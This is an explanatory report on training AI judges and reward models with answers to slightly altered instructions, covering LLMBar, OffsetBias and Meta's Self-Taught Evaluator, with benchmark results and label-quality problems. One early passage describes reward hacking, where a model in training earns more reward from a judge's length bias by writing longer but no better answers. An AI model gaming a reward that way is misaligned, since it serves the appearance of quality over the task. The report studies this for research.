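# Training AI judges on answers to an altered instruction

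## Why training a judge needs a believable wrong answer

In artificial intelligence research, a judge is a language model that compares two responses to an instruction and picks the better one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from large amounts of text. The judge's prompt contains the instruction, both responses and a set of criteria. The judge usually writes out some reasoning before giving its verdict, A or B.

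To train a judge, developers need pairs of responses and must already know which response in each pair is better. One way to get such pairs without asking people is to alter an instruction slightly, have a model answer the altered version well, and use that answer as the worse response to the original instruction. Researchers used this method in 2023 to write test questions for judges. In 2024, groups at NC Research and at Meta used it to create training data.

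### What judges are for

A developer can sample sixteen answers to a question, have a judge rank them, and keep the best. Judges' verdicts are also used to train other models to imitate some of their responses and avoid others. Judges replace human raters too. Many public leaderboards rank chatbots by the verdicts of one fixed judge, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments in companies' own evaluation systems.

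A reward model does a similar job, but it gives each response a score r instead of a verdict. The usual training formula turns two scores into a probability that the first response is better: exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). For example, scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Training uses pairs in which the better response is already known, and adjusts the scores so that this response gets a high probability.

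Flaws in a judge can spread to the models that learn from it. If the judge favors long answers, a model in training can earn more reward by writing longer answers that are no better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists this exploitation, known as reward hacking, among the main reasons to care about judges' biases.

### The price of human labels

Judges are trained as standard on preference pairs. Each pair is an instruction with two responses, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). For the instruction "Name the capital of Australia", the chosen response could be "Canberra" and the rejected one "Sydney". Traditionally, people supply these labels.

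Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labeled pair costs about $1.30. They divided what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples, so the figure covers only annotators' pay. Pairs that language models both wrote and labeled cost one to two cents each. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human-labeled pairs, and models trained on that many performed about as well on chat tasks as they had before training. On those tasks, human data overtook synthetic data only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never did on summarization. These experiments trained chat models, not judges, but both kinds of training use preference pairs.

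Professional data costs far more to organize. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a contract of roughly $500,000 as small. The vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early ones. Buyers must book work in mathematics and programming weeks ahead. People also disagree about which response is better. In *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labeled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% of the chat comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons.

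Human labels also become outdated. Annotators compare responses from the models available at the time, and later models make different and usually subtler mistakes. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) gives this, along with cost, as a reason for training Meta's judge without human labels. In machine translation, for example, companies collect human editors' corrections to an older system's output. *StalePO* (2026) describes these corrections as typically worse than the current system's own translations on most measures of quality, so the text marked "chosen" may be worse than what the model already writes.

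*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports results from a chat product whose developers kept collecting preferences. On later pairs, reward models picked the preferred response about 55 to 60% of the time for static chats and 50 to 55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model that had the December 2024 batch in its training data reached 74% on that batch's static chats and 67% on its interactive ones. Some of the gap may come from changes in users and topics, but either way the developers had to keep buying labels.

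### Labels that follow from how the pair was made

Banerjee and colleagues got their cheap labels from a judge, which is little help to someone who does not yet have a good judge. A label by construction avoids this problem because the preference follows from how the pair was made, and no human or model has to decide it.

Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the full request and once without the condition about the letter. The developer then pairs both poems with the full request and labels the first as chosen and the second as rejected. Nobody has to compare the poems, as long as the first poem meets the condition and the second does not meet it by accident.

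A preference pair comes with a label but no reasoning, and a judge that reasons needs examples of reasoning to train on. Developers produce these by rejection sampling, in which they sample several judgments of the same pair and keep only those whose verdict matches the label. For example, if response B is the preferred one and nine of the model's 15 judgments choose B, the developer discards the other six and trains the model on one or more of the nine. The filter depends only on the verdict, so it also keeps judgments that choose B for a bad reason.

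The order of the responses also matters, because a judge can have position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. A judge with a strong bias answers "A" for a pair and still answers "A" after the two responses switch places. Norman and colleagues measured this bias in 21 judges on one widely used test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none, while Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, chose its favored position about 69% of the time. Strong models can also be inconsistent on harder material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

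Developers put the chosen response first in about half of the training pairs and second in the rest. In testing, they can report position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. A judge that always answers "A" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy over both orders but zero on position-consistent accuracy.

### RewardBench

Most of the work on this method reports results on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models and judges. Earlier work tested reward models on held-out human preference data, where disagreement among annotators limited accuracy to 60–70%. RewardBench instead uses 2,985 pairs of answers, in four categories, with a checkable reason for each label, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

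| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer to an everyday request | A clearly weaker answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer that does what the instruction asks | An answer of similar polish that is slightly worse or misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request, or help with a harmless one that sounds harmful | The opposite |
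| Reasoning | 1,431 | A correct mathematical solution or working code | A solution or program with an error |

A judge earns a point when it prefers the chosen response, so guessing scores 50%. The overall score is usually the mean of the four categories, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes. The original leaderboard also counted a fifth part, drawn from older preference datasets, at half weight. Including it changes results slightly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scores 75.4 with the fifth part and about 76 without it.

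The same model scores 97.6% on Chat but only 58.9% on Chat Hard, somewhat better than chance, when the poor answer looks good. Of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, 226 have a rejected response that answers a similar but different instruction. These pairs come from LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark that tests whether judges prefer a response that follows the instruction over a more polished one that does not. Training a judge on altered instructions therefore gives it examples similar to about half of Chat Hard, which matters when interpreting its score in that category.

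The best current models are close to a perfect score on RewardBench. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the 21 judges scored between 82.9% and 95.6%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a successor, has four responses per instruction instead of two, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it. In Focus, one of its six parts, the rejected responses are again answers to rewritten instructions.

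### Two demands on the rejected response

The rejected response must be definitely worse than the chosen one. If it is actually better, the label is wrong, and rejection sampling makes the problem worse because the filter discards sound judgments and keeps those whose reasoning leads to the wrong verdict.

The wrong answer has to be well written. Suppose every rejected response in a training set is short, clumsy or full of typing errors. A judge can then get every pair right from the responses alone, and nothing in its training rewards it for reading the instruction. It will fail when given a fluent response to the wrong question.

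Reward models do take such shortcuts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model pick the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems, first with the problem in its input and then without it. Average accuracy over four problem sets fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%, compared with 64.4% without a reward model, so most of the benefit remained when the problem was removed. Mathematics favors this shortcut, though, because a worked solution repeats much of its problem. The reward model also made some use of the problem when it had one, since its scores changed more when the problem was wrong or had altered numbers than when it was missing.

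Length is another shortcut. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, wrote a small set of pairs in which the worse response was longer. GPT-3.5 judged 20.6% of them correctly and Auto-J, a model trained as a judge, 11.8%, both far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o judged 91.2% correctly. Most existing judges had learned to favor length because the chosen responses in their training data tended to be longer than the rejected ones. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, still list length and an overly agreeable tone among the cues that reward models learn in place of the prompt's intent. The problem has shrunk among general-purpose models. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although they measured it on ordinary pairs that weren't designed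 to mislead.

The common sources of rejected responses tend to meet one demand at the expense of the other. A developer can take the rejected response from a weaker model, such as a smaller one or one with fewer examples in its prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes early work that did this, but the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer and often has a recognizable style. A developer can also sample many responses, score them with an existing reward model, and pair the highest with the lowest. The label is then only as reliable as the reward model, and in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), this method did not produce better chat models as the number of samples grew. A third method is to prompt a model for a bad answer, as Park and colleagues did to get a fluent guide to opening an online store that wrongly requires a physical shop first.

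### The energy list and the water list

Altering the instruction is an attempt to meet both demands at once, and an example from the appendix of *OffsetBias* shows how. The original instruction is to name ten things people can do to conserve energy. The chosen response is a plain list of ten short lines, including turning off lights, sealing windows against drafts, washing clothes in cold water and taking public transportation.

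Park and colleagues then had GPT-4 write an altered instruction, one close to the original that asks for something different. Their prompt required that correct answers to the two instructions look as similar as possible, but that a correct answer to the new one be incorrect for the original. GPT-4 wrote a request for ten measures households can adopt to reduce water usage. It also answered that request in earnest, with a sentence of explanation for each measure, including fixing leaks, fitting low-flow showerheads, catching the cold water in a bucket while the shower warms up, mulching the garden and installing a rain barrel.

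The researchers used this water list as the rejected response to the energy question. Such a response is off-target, meaning that it answers the altered instruction well but the original one badly. The water list contains no planted error and is longer and more detailed than the energy list, so a judge that compared only the two texts would probably prefer it. It is the worse response only because the instruction asks about energy, and it would be the better one if the instruction asked about water.

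The label is based on the assumption that an answer to the altered instruction fails the original one, which is not entirely true here. Shorter showers appear on both lists, and running the washing machine only when it is full, another item on the water list, saves electricity as well as water. The label is still correct because mulch and rain barrels do nothing for a household's energy use, while the whole energy list is on topic. A smaller alteration could have made the label wrong. If GPT-4 had changed the request to ten ways for households to conserve energy, its fuller answer might well have been the better response to the original question, and the judge would have learned to reject it. Changing the request to one for a pancake recipe would have kept the label correct, but a judge could then reject the response by its topic alone.

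## 2023 to July 2024: from test questions for judges to training data

Knowing which prompt produced each of the two goldfish poems was enough to label them. In July 2023, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues) used this idea to train chat models without human labels. Its rejected responses were mostly bad answers to the original request. In October 2023, the judge benchmark LLMBar instead used good answers to a slightly different request, and in July 2024 Park and colleagues used part of LLMBar's method to create training data.

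### Labels from opposite prompts

In 2023, developers who wanted to avoid human labels could sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a language model which was better. Two samples from one model are often about equally good, so the judging model's choice can be close to random. In one conversation from the RLCD paper, a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation and then wants to call that person something offensive. Both sampled responses help the user do it, and Meta's LLaMA-7B gave one a 58% chance of being better.

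Yang and colleagues instead wrote two versions of each prompt, one to encourage the quality they wanted and one to discourage it. They marked the response to the encouraging version as chosen and the other as rejected. For the conversation about the insult, the chosen response calls it a bad idea that could seriously affect the person's life, and the rejected one tells the user to go ahead.

The two versions of the prompt differed in a short description of the assistant. For helpfulness, one ended with "Assistant (giving a helpful response):" and the other with "Assistant (giving an unhelpful response):". For harmlessness, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of phrases, such as "thoughtful response" and "thoughtless response". They kept the rest of the wording similar so that the responses would differ as little as possible except in the intended quality. The user's request stayed the same, so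 the rejected response was what this report calls a directly degraded response, which a developer gets by asking a model to answer badly or by inserting errors into a good answer.

A prompt for another task came closer to altering the instruction. Users supplied a story premise and asked for an outline. In one discouraging version of the prompt, the assistant's reply began by calling the premise a bit difficult and offering an outline "on a slightly different topic". The model then continued the reply with an outline that might suit a different premise well.

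Yang and colleagues tested the labels by training reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and comparing them with 2,000 human preferences. When LLaMA-7B generated the responses, the reward models matched human preferences on 64.4% of helpfulness pairs and 52.4% of harmlessness pairs, compared with 60.6% and 35.6% for reward models trained on LLaMA-7B's own judgments. With the larger LLaMA-30B, the two kinds of reward model were almost equal on helpfulness, at 66.7% and 66.2% respectively.

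In another experiment, the researchers kept the responses to the opposite prompts but had LLaMA relabel them. GPT-4 then compared chat models trained on these labels with chat models trained on the original ones, which were based on the prompt behind each response. When the 7B model did the relabeling, GPT-4 preferred the results of the original labels in 76 to 89% of cases, depending on the task. With the 30B model, the range was 36 to 55%, so the original labels helped most when the model available as a judge was weak.

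Yang and colleagues describe their method as trading borderline examples for more accurate labels. A response that a model made unhelpful on request is often easy to recognize, so a judge learns little from it about borderline cases. The researchers suggest that later work could bring the two responses in each pair closer together.

### LLMBar

A good test for judges needs pairs of responses that are hard to choose between and labels that few people would dispute. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argued that existing tests often lacked such labels. Those tests used randomly sampled pairs and crowdworkers' preferences, and in two well-known datasets people agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time. In one pair, the instruction asks for a question with a yes-or-no answer. The responses are "Did you have lunch today?"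 and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the first is labeled as better.

LLMBar has 419 pairs of responses, judged only on whether they do what the instruction asks. The researchers drew the 100 pairs in its Natural set from existing datasets, and discarded or rewrote every pair that had no clear winner. The other 319 pairs are adversarial and fall into four groups. In these pairs, the rejected response doesn't follow the instruction but tends to look better, for example because of a more polished tone or a tidier format.

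| Group | Pairs | Source of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | An answer to an altered instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, with a request for an unhelpful answer that looks right |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers, by hand |

GPT-4 was poor at producing material for GPTOut. Most of its attempts were either correct or too obviously useless to fool anyone. One handwritten pair is about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The chosen response says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum. The rejected one is a long paragraph about Catalonia's culture, economy and politics that never mentions the referendum.

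### Finding a neighboring instruction

For the Neighbor group, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction from a large dataset and searched the same dataset for another with a similar meaning, so they did not have to write any altered instructions.

The search relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. If I is the original instruction, D the dataset and sim the cosine similarity, the altered instruction I′ is

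I′ = arg max sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

The search ignores every instruction whose similarity to the original is ε or higher and returns the most similar one left. Suppose ε is 0.9 and three other instructions have similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30. The search skips the first, which is probably a paraphrase, and returns the second. Without the threshold, it would return the first, and a good answer to a paraphrase is also a good answer to the original.

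The chosen response usually came from a weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The rejected response was the dataset's existing answer to the neighboring instruction, and it came from a stronger source. That source was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the Alpaca dataset, ChatGPT in ShareGPT, and people in OpenAssistant. The researchers wanted this mismatch because it tends to make the off-target response the better written of the two.

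### Having GPT-4 alter the instruction

For the GPTInst group, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. The prompt set three conditions:

1. The new request must be closely related to the original but different from it.
2. A correct answer to the new request must look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original.
3. That answer must still be wrong as an answer to the original.

ChatGPT then answered the altered instruction, and its answer became the rejected response. Zeng and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT write the altered instruction, but it almost always failed.

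GPT-4 usually replaced a phrase with a related one. A question about how to start an interesting conversation with a stranger became one about how to end a conversation politely. "What does the phrase 'smaller fish to fry' mean?" became the same question about "bigger fish to fry". The second alteration tests judges well because only the new phrase is a common English idiom. The off-target response explains that idiom correctly, and a judge that recognizes the explanation may not notice that the user asked about smaller fish.

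The habit made the GPTInst alterations less varied than the neighbors from the search. GPT-4 also did not always meet the third condition. One of its alterations turns a question about why people feel remorse when they see their actions as immoral into one about why they feel guilt when they believe their behavior is unethical. A good answer to the second question would also answer the first quite well, so a pair made this way could easily have the wrong label.

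### The filter and the manual check

Zeng and colleagues kept only candidate pairs that were hard for judges. They ran four judging prompts on ChatGPT and showed each pair in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. They discarded any pair for which five or more verdicts were correct.

Such a filter also keeps mislabeled pairs. A judge that evaluates one correctly disagrees with its label, so the filter counts the pair as hard. The researchers therefore read every remaining pair themselves and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

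One of the surviving pairs began with a request in Alpaca to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. The search returned a neighbor, a request for how to calculate the surface area of a cube, which needs a method rather than a number. LLaMA-7B answered the original with "144". Alpaca's answer to the neighbor explains the calculation in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s², where s is the side length.

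Because of how the pair was constructed, "144" was labeled the better response. But a cube has six square faces, so the correct area is 6 × 4² = 96. The response labeled better was therefore a wrong number, while the other gave a correct formula. The researchers changed 144 to 96 by hand. To get the finished item right, a judge has to choose the bare number "96" over an explanation that is longer and looks more helpful but never gives the area of this cube.

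The mistake came from the weak model that wrote the chosen response, not from the alteration, which worked as intended. Using a weak model there makes the rejected response look better by comparison, but it also makes such mistakes more likely.

Two of the paper's authors who had not helped assemble the items judged a random sample to check the finished labels. They agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural ones.

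### How the judges of 2023 did

The judges in the original experiments are long out of date, but their scores explain why researchers began to train on this kind of pair. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders of the responses.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4, best prompt overall | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
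| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was almost always right on natural pairs but wrong in more than a third of its judgments in the Neighbor group, where ChatGPT scored far below chance. Zeng and colleagues also report how often each judge gave the same verdict after the responses switched places. Combined with the accuracy figures, this shows that ChatGPT chose the right response in both orders on only 6 of the 134 Neighbor pairs. It chose the off-target response both times on 92 pairs, and its verdict changed with the order on the remaining 36. Position bias therefore accounts for only a minority of its errors, and most came from consistently preferring the better-written answer to the wrong question. GPT-4 got 79 pairs right in both orders and 41 wrong in both.

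ChatGPT's scores are misleadingly low because the filter selected pairs on which ChatGPT failed. But models that were not used in the filtering also did badly. Zeng and colleagues tested two public reward models on the Neighbor pairs. The one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9%, and the one trained on labels from people scored 38.1%.

GPT-4 did poorly partly because it judged by the wrong criteria. Its accuracy on Neighbor rose from 64.2% to 78.7% when the researchers added a few rules to the prompt, the first of which put carrying out the instruction ahead of detail and helpfulness. The best prompt overall also had GPT-4 write its own reference answer and a few questions that a good response should satisfy. This raised accuracy on Neighbor to 85.4% but lowered it slightly on GPTOut.

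Asking for an explanation before the verdict did not help. With the rules in place, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on Neighbor from 78.7% to 75.0%, and the researchers noticed that the explanations often favored the more polished response. Models trained to reason at length do judge better when they reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model that can answer with or without such reasoning. On Chat Hard, the RewardBench category that includes the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, the model scored 60.1% without reasoning and 78.8% with it. Giving it a written set of criteria but no reasoning raised the score only to 68.9%.

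Researchers still use LLMBar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose grading judges without labels, by counting how often the judges contradict themselves. To test this measure, they compared 13 models' rates of self-contradiction with their error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80.

Small judges still often misjudge the adversarial pairs. *VERA* (2026), a study of how to keep improving a judge as new labeled examples arrive, tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After ordinary training on judging data, they averaged 56% and 55% across the four adversarial groups. The study's own method raised these scores to 65% and 70%. GPT-4 had scored 73% in 2023 with a plain prompt. Ordinary training on judging data evidently doesn't guarantee that a small model will check what the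 instruction asked for.

### OffsetBias: the recipe as training data

Park and colleagues used LLMBar and other tests to find where judges go wrong, and identified six biases. Judges favored responses that were long, that contained specific details such as numbers and citations, or that described familiar facts when the instruction asked about something else. They also favored responses that summarized a text the user had forgotten to include, and responses that continued the user's text or answered a question inside it when the user had asked for something else.

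The researchers wanted training pairs in which the rejected response had the attractive qualities and the chosen one was correct. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but could not get the difficulty right. Specifying the kind of error worked better. They settled on two methods: inserting errors into an answer and altering the instruction. The second, which they call the off-topic response method, adapts the recipe for GPTInst.

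The original instructions came from four public datasets, including Alpaca. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each one, using nearly the same prompt as Zeng and colleagues, with the same three conditions. GPT-4 then answered yes or no to whether the two instructions asked for the same thing. This check was meant to remove alterations like the change from remorse to guilt.

In the new off-target pairs, the chosen response came from GPT-3.5 or was the answer already in the dataset. The rejected response was always GPT-4's answer to the altered instruction, so the stronger model wrote the wrong answer, as in the Neighbor group. This also counteracted a bias that judges had learned from existing preference data, where GPT-4 had written many of the chosen responses and a judge could do well by favoring its style.

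Finally, the researchers had every pair judged by GPT-3.5 and by an 8B model they had trained on existing preference data. If both were right, the researchers dropped the pair as too easy. This filter was milder than LLMBar's, since one wrong judgment was enough to keep a pair.

Across both methods, the checks on the responses and the difficulty filter removed about 60% of the candidates, so the researchers must have generated roughly 21,000 pairs to keep 8,504. Of the pairs kept, 3,062 are off-target and 5,442 have inserted errors.

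The pipeline replaced LLMBar's manual reading with GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, so it could produce thousands of pairs instead of hundreds. But the question is only about the two instructions. The cube pair would have passed, because asking for a number differs from asking for a method, and no step in the off-topic method would have caught the wrong answer "144". The difficulty filter would then probably have kept the pair, since a judge that rejected "144" would have been counted as mistaken. GPT-3.5 makes fewer such errors than LLaMA-7B, so faulty chosen responses were probably less common in OffsetBias than among LLMBar's candidates, but the filter still selects for them.

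### Results for an 8B judge

Park and colleagues trained two judges from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the first on about 268,000 existing examples, most of them single responses with scores and the rest preference pairs. For the second, they added the 8,504 new pairs, about 3% of its training data. The training data for both judges included every preference pair in both orders. When given a pair, the judges named the better response without giving any reasoning. The table shows their accuracy on LLMBar, again in percent and averaged over both orders.

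| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no judge training | 75.0 | 32.1 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 47.8 |
| Trained on existing data | 81.5 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 57.6 |
| Trained on existing data and OffsetBias | 86.5 | 81.0 | 91.8 | 60.6 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.5 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 74.5 | 76.1 |

Training on existing data had already doubled the 8B model's accuracy on Neighbor. The new pairs added another 17 points there and 18 on GPTInst, enough for the model to score higher than GPT-4o on both groups. On GPTOut, where the rejected response is a bad answer to the original instruction, the gain was one point. That group has only 47 pairs, each judged twice, so one point is one more correct judgment.

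The large gains came on test items that closely resemble the training data. The GPTInst items and the off-target training pairs come from nearly the same GPT-4 prompt, and both projects took some of their instructions from Alpaca. The score of 91.8% is therefore better evidence that the judge learned to recognize this particular trap than that it judges well in general. The Neighbor result is somewhat stronger evidence of general judgment, because a search chose those altered instructions without GPT-4. The judge had learned to notice mismatches with the instruction that did not come from GPT-4's habit of swapping phrases.

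Accuracy rose less on other tests, from 73.7% to 77.9% on a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers and from 76.2% to 83.6% on a test of whether judges prefer honest responses. The pairs with inserted errors contributed to all these results, although an ablation shows that performance on LLMBar depended heavily on the off-target pairs. The judge also became more consistent across three benchmarks, giving the same verdict in both orders of the answers on 89.0% of pairs, up from 79.5%, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4o.

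The researchers had also written 80 test pairs covering the six biases. Accuracy on these rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. The largest gain was on instructions that refer to a missing text, where accuracy rose from 34.6% to 92.3%. When the rejected response answered a question inside the user's text instead of the user's request, accuracy rose only from 29.2% to 50%, the level of guessing. This low score is surprising, because the rejected responses in the training data were also good answers to the wrong instruction. The judge may do worse here because the wrong instruction is in the prompt and can be mistaken for the real one.

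### The same pairs in a reward model

Park and colleagues also added their pairs to an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. Training a finished model only on new data can erase some of what it learned earlier. To avoid this, they trained a second reward model on the new pairs and about 71,500 examples from the original training data, then merged the weights of the two models in equal parts. The table gives the scores on RewardBench.

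| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| With OffsetBias | 97.2 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 90.6 |

In Chat Hard, the new model got 71 more of the 456 pairs right. Much of that gain could again come from the LLMBar pairs in the category, which resemble the training data. In Chat, where the better response is usually the better-looking one, errors rose from 2 to 10 out of 358 pairs.

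A small loss of this kind is to be expected, given the design of the data. In the new pairs, the rejected response is meant to be the more attractive one, so a model trained on many of them can learn to penalize good writing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples to a bias introduces the opposite bias. They recommend adding the pairs to ordinary preference data rather than using them alone.

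On the researchers' own test pairs, the reward model went from 7 of 17 correct to 14 where the worse response was longer, but fell from 11 of 12 to 7 where the worse response described a familiar fact. The question about smaller fish to fry is a trap of the second kind, so one might have expected training on altered instructions to help. With only 12 pairs, the drop could be partly chance, but Park and colleagues take it as a sign that their method may not cover every bias they had identified.

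Researchers soon used the pairs and the reward model for more than judging. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025), which proposes a simpler way to train chat models on rewards, uses all 8,504 pairs as training data. The study had first tried a standard set of human preferences, but the accompanying reward models sometimes scored the rejected response above the chosen one.

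## August 2024: Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues at Meta trained a judge, the Self-Taught Evaluator, on altered-instruction pairs alone. In OffsetBias, off-target pairs had made up only about 1% of the judge's training data, and the judge gave its verdicts without reasoning. The Self-Taught Evaluator explains its reasoning before each verdict, which it learned to do from examples written by language models. Training ran for five rounds, and in each round after the first, the examples came from the judge trained in the previous round. The score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3 without any human preference labels.

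### Sorting the instructions

The method starts with human-written instructions, without responses or labels. Wang and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. An instruction could be a single message or a conversation that ended in a request.

Chat logs can be noisy and unbalanced in topic and difficulty, so the researchers first sorted the instructions with Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, an open language model from the French company Mistral AI. Mixtral assigned each instruction to one of 15 categories, such as coding, creative writing, summarization or asking for advice. It also rated the instruction's complexity from 1 to 10 and estimated how long the answer should be. The researchers kept 20,582 instructions from the reasoning category because they expected these to be challenging.

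Most of the selected instructions were shorter than 500 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), while WildChat as a whole has a cluster of very long ones, including transcripts and programming requests. A larger share of the selected instructions than of WildChat involved logic or science, and a smaller share were about relationships or entertainment.

### One prompt for the altered instruction and its answer

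Mixtral wrote both responses in every pair. It first answered the original instruction in the ordinary way, and this answer became the chosen response.

For the rejected response, the researchers gave Mixtral a prompt that contained the original instruction and the chosen response. They asked for two things in a single reply:

1. A modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the user's.
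2. A high-quality answer that suits the modified instruction but is not a good response to the original one.

Fixed headings separated the two parts of the reply so that a program could extract the answer. In the paper's notation, x is the original instruction, x′ is the altered one, y_w is the answer to x, and y_l is the answer to x′. The label y_w ≻ y_l means that y_w is the better response to x. The judge later receives x and the two answers, but never x′.

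This recipe is looser than the one in LLMBar and OffsetBias. Wang and colleagues did not require correct answers to the two instructions to look as similar as possible, as those projects did. They also had no equivalent of Park and colleagues' yes-or-no question about whether the two instructions asked for the same thing.

Showing the model the chosen response may have partly compensated for this. In LLMBar, ChatGPT answered the altered instruction without seeing the chosen response, whereas Mixtral saw it and could copy its length, layout and phrasing. In the one pair the paper prints, about the percentage difference between two numbers, the two responses are almost identical. The prompt also stated explicitly that Mixtral's answer should fail the original request. A model could meet that condition by writing a worse answer instead of an off-target one, although the prompt's demand for high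 quality discourages this.

In the earlier projects, a stronger model usually wrote the rejected response, so a judge could learn to distrust that model's style. Using Mixtral to write both responses also avoided this problem, because the judge could not use the model's style to tell which response was rejected.

### Collecting judgments

Wang and colleagues used rejection sampling to get examples of reasoning. They gave the judging model the standard prompt from RewardBench and MT-Bench, an older test based on human votes. With this prompt, they instructed the model to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. The model then writes a short explanation and ends with A or B.

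For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. Put the chosen response first or second at random.
2. Sample 15 judgments from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Discard every judgment whose verdict contradicts the label.
4. Keep one of the remaining judgments, picked at random. If none remain, drop the pair.

With 20,582 instructions, this comes to about 309,000 judgments per round. Finally, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples with the verdicts A and B. Random ordering alone would not have guaranteed this balance. A judge that leans toward A reaches the correct verdict more often when the chosen response comes first, so more of those pairs survive. A judge trained on this surplus of A verdicts could lean toward A even more.

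If each judgment matches the label with probability p, and the 15 samples are independent, the pair stays in the training set with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵. A pair that the current judge gets right 2% of the time has a 26% chance of staying. If the next judge gets it right 20% of the time, the chance rises to 96%. Wang and colleagues therefore expected the training set to grow as the judge improved, which they describe as a kind of automatic curriculum.

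The same formula shows that the filter gives little protection against wrong labels. Suppose an altered instruction is so close to the original that the off-target response is the better one. If the judge mistakenly prefers the other response 10% of the time, there is a 79% chance that at least one of its 15 judgments is wrong. The procedure then keeps a wrong judgment as a training example.

Even so, this filter is less harmful than the difficulty filters in LLMBar and OffsetBias, which removed easy pairs and so raised the share of mislabeled ones. Wang and colleagues kept all the easy pairs and removed those the judge got wrong every time, which included some mislabeled pairs as well as the hardest correctly labeled ones.

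The last step was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text. The researchers applied it only to the judgment j, a sequence of tokens j₁, j₂ and so on. For each example, training reduces

−Σₜ log P(jₜ | x, y_A, y_B, j₁, …, jₜ₋₁)

where y_A and y_B are the responses in the order shown. The model gets better at predicting each token of the judgment from the instruction, the responses and the judgment so far. It gets no practice at writing the responses themselves. It also never sees a judgment whose verdict contradicts the label, since the filter has removed them all.

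### What changes from round to round

Each round trains a new judge from Llama-3-70B-Instruct rather than from the previous judge. The second judge therefore inherits the first judge's progress only by training on its judgments.

| | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that the researchers train | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | A fresh copy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| Instructions | 20,582 from WildChat | The same |
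| Source of the judgments | Mixtral | The judge from the previous round |
| Pairs in the training set | Those with at least one correct judgment from Mixtral | Those with at least one correct judgment from the previous judge |
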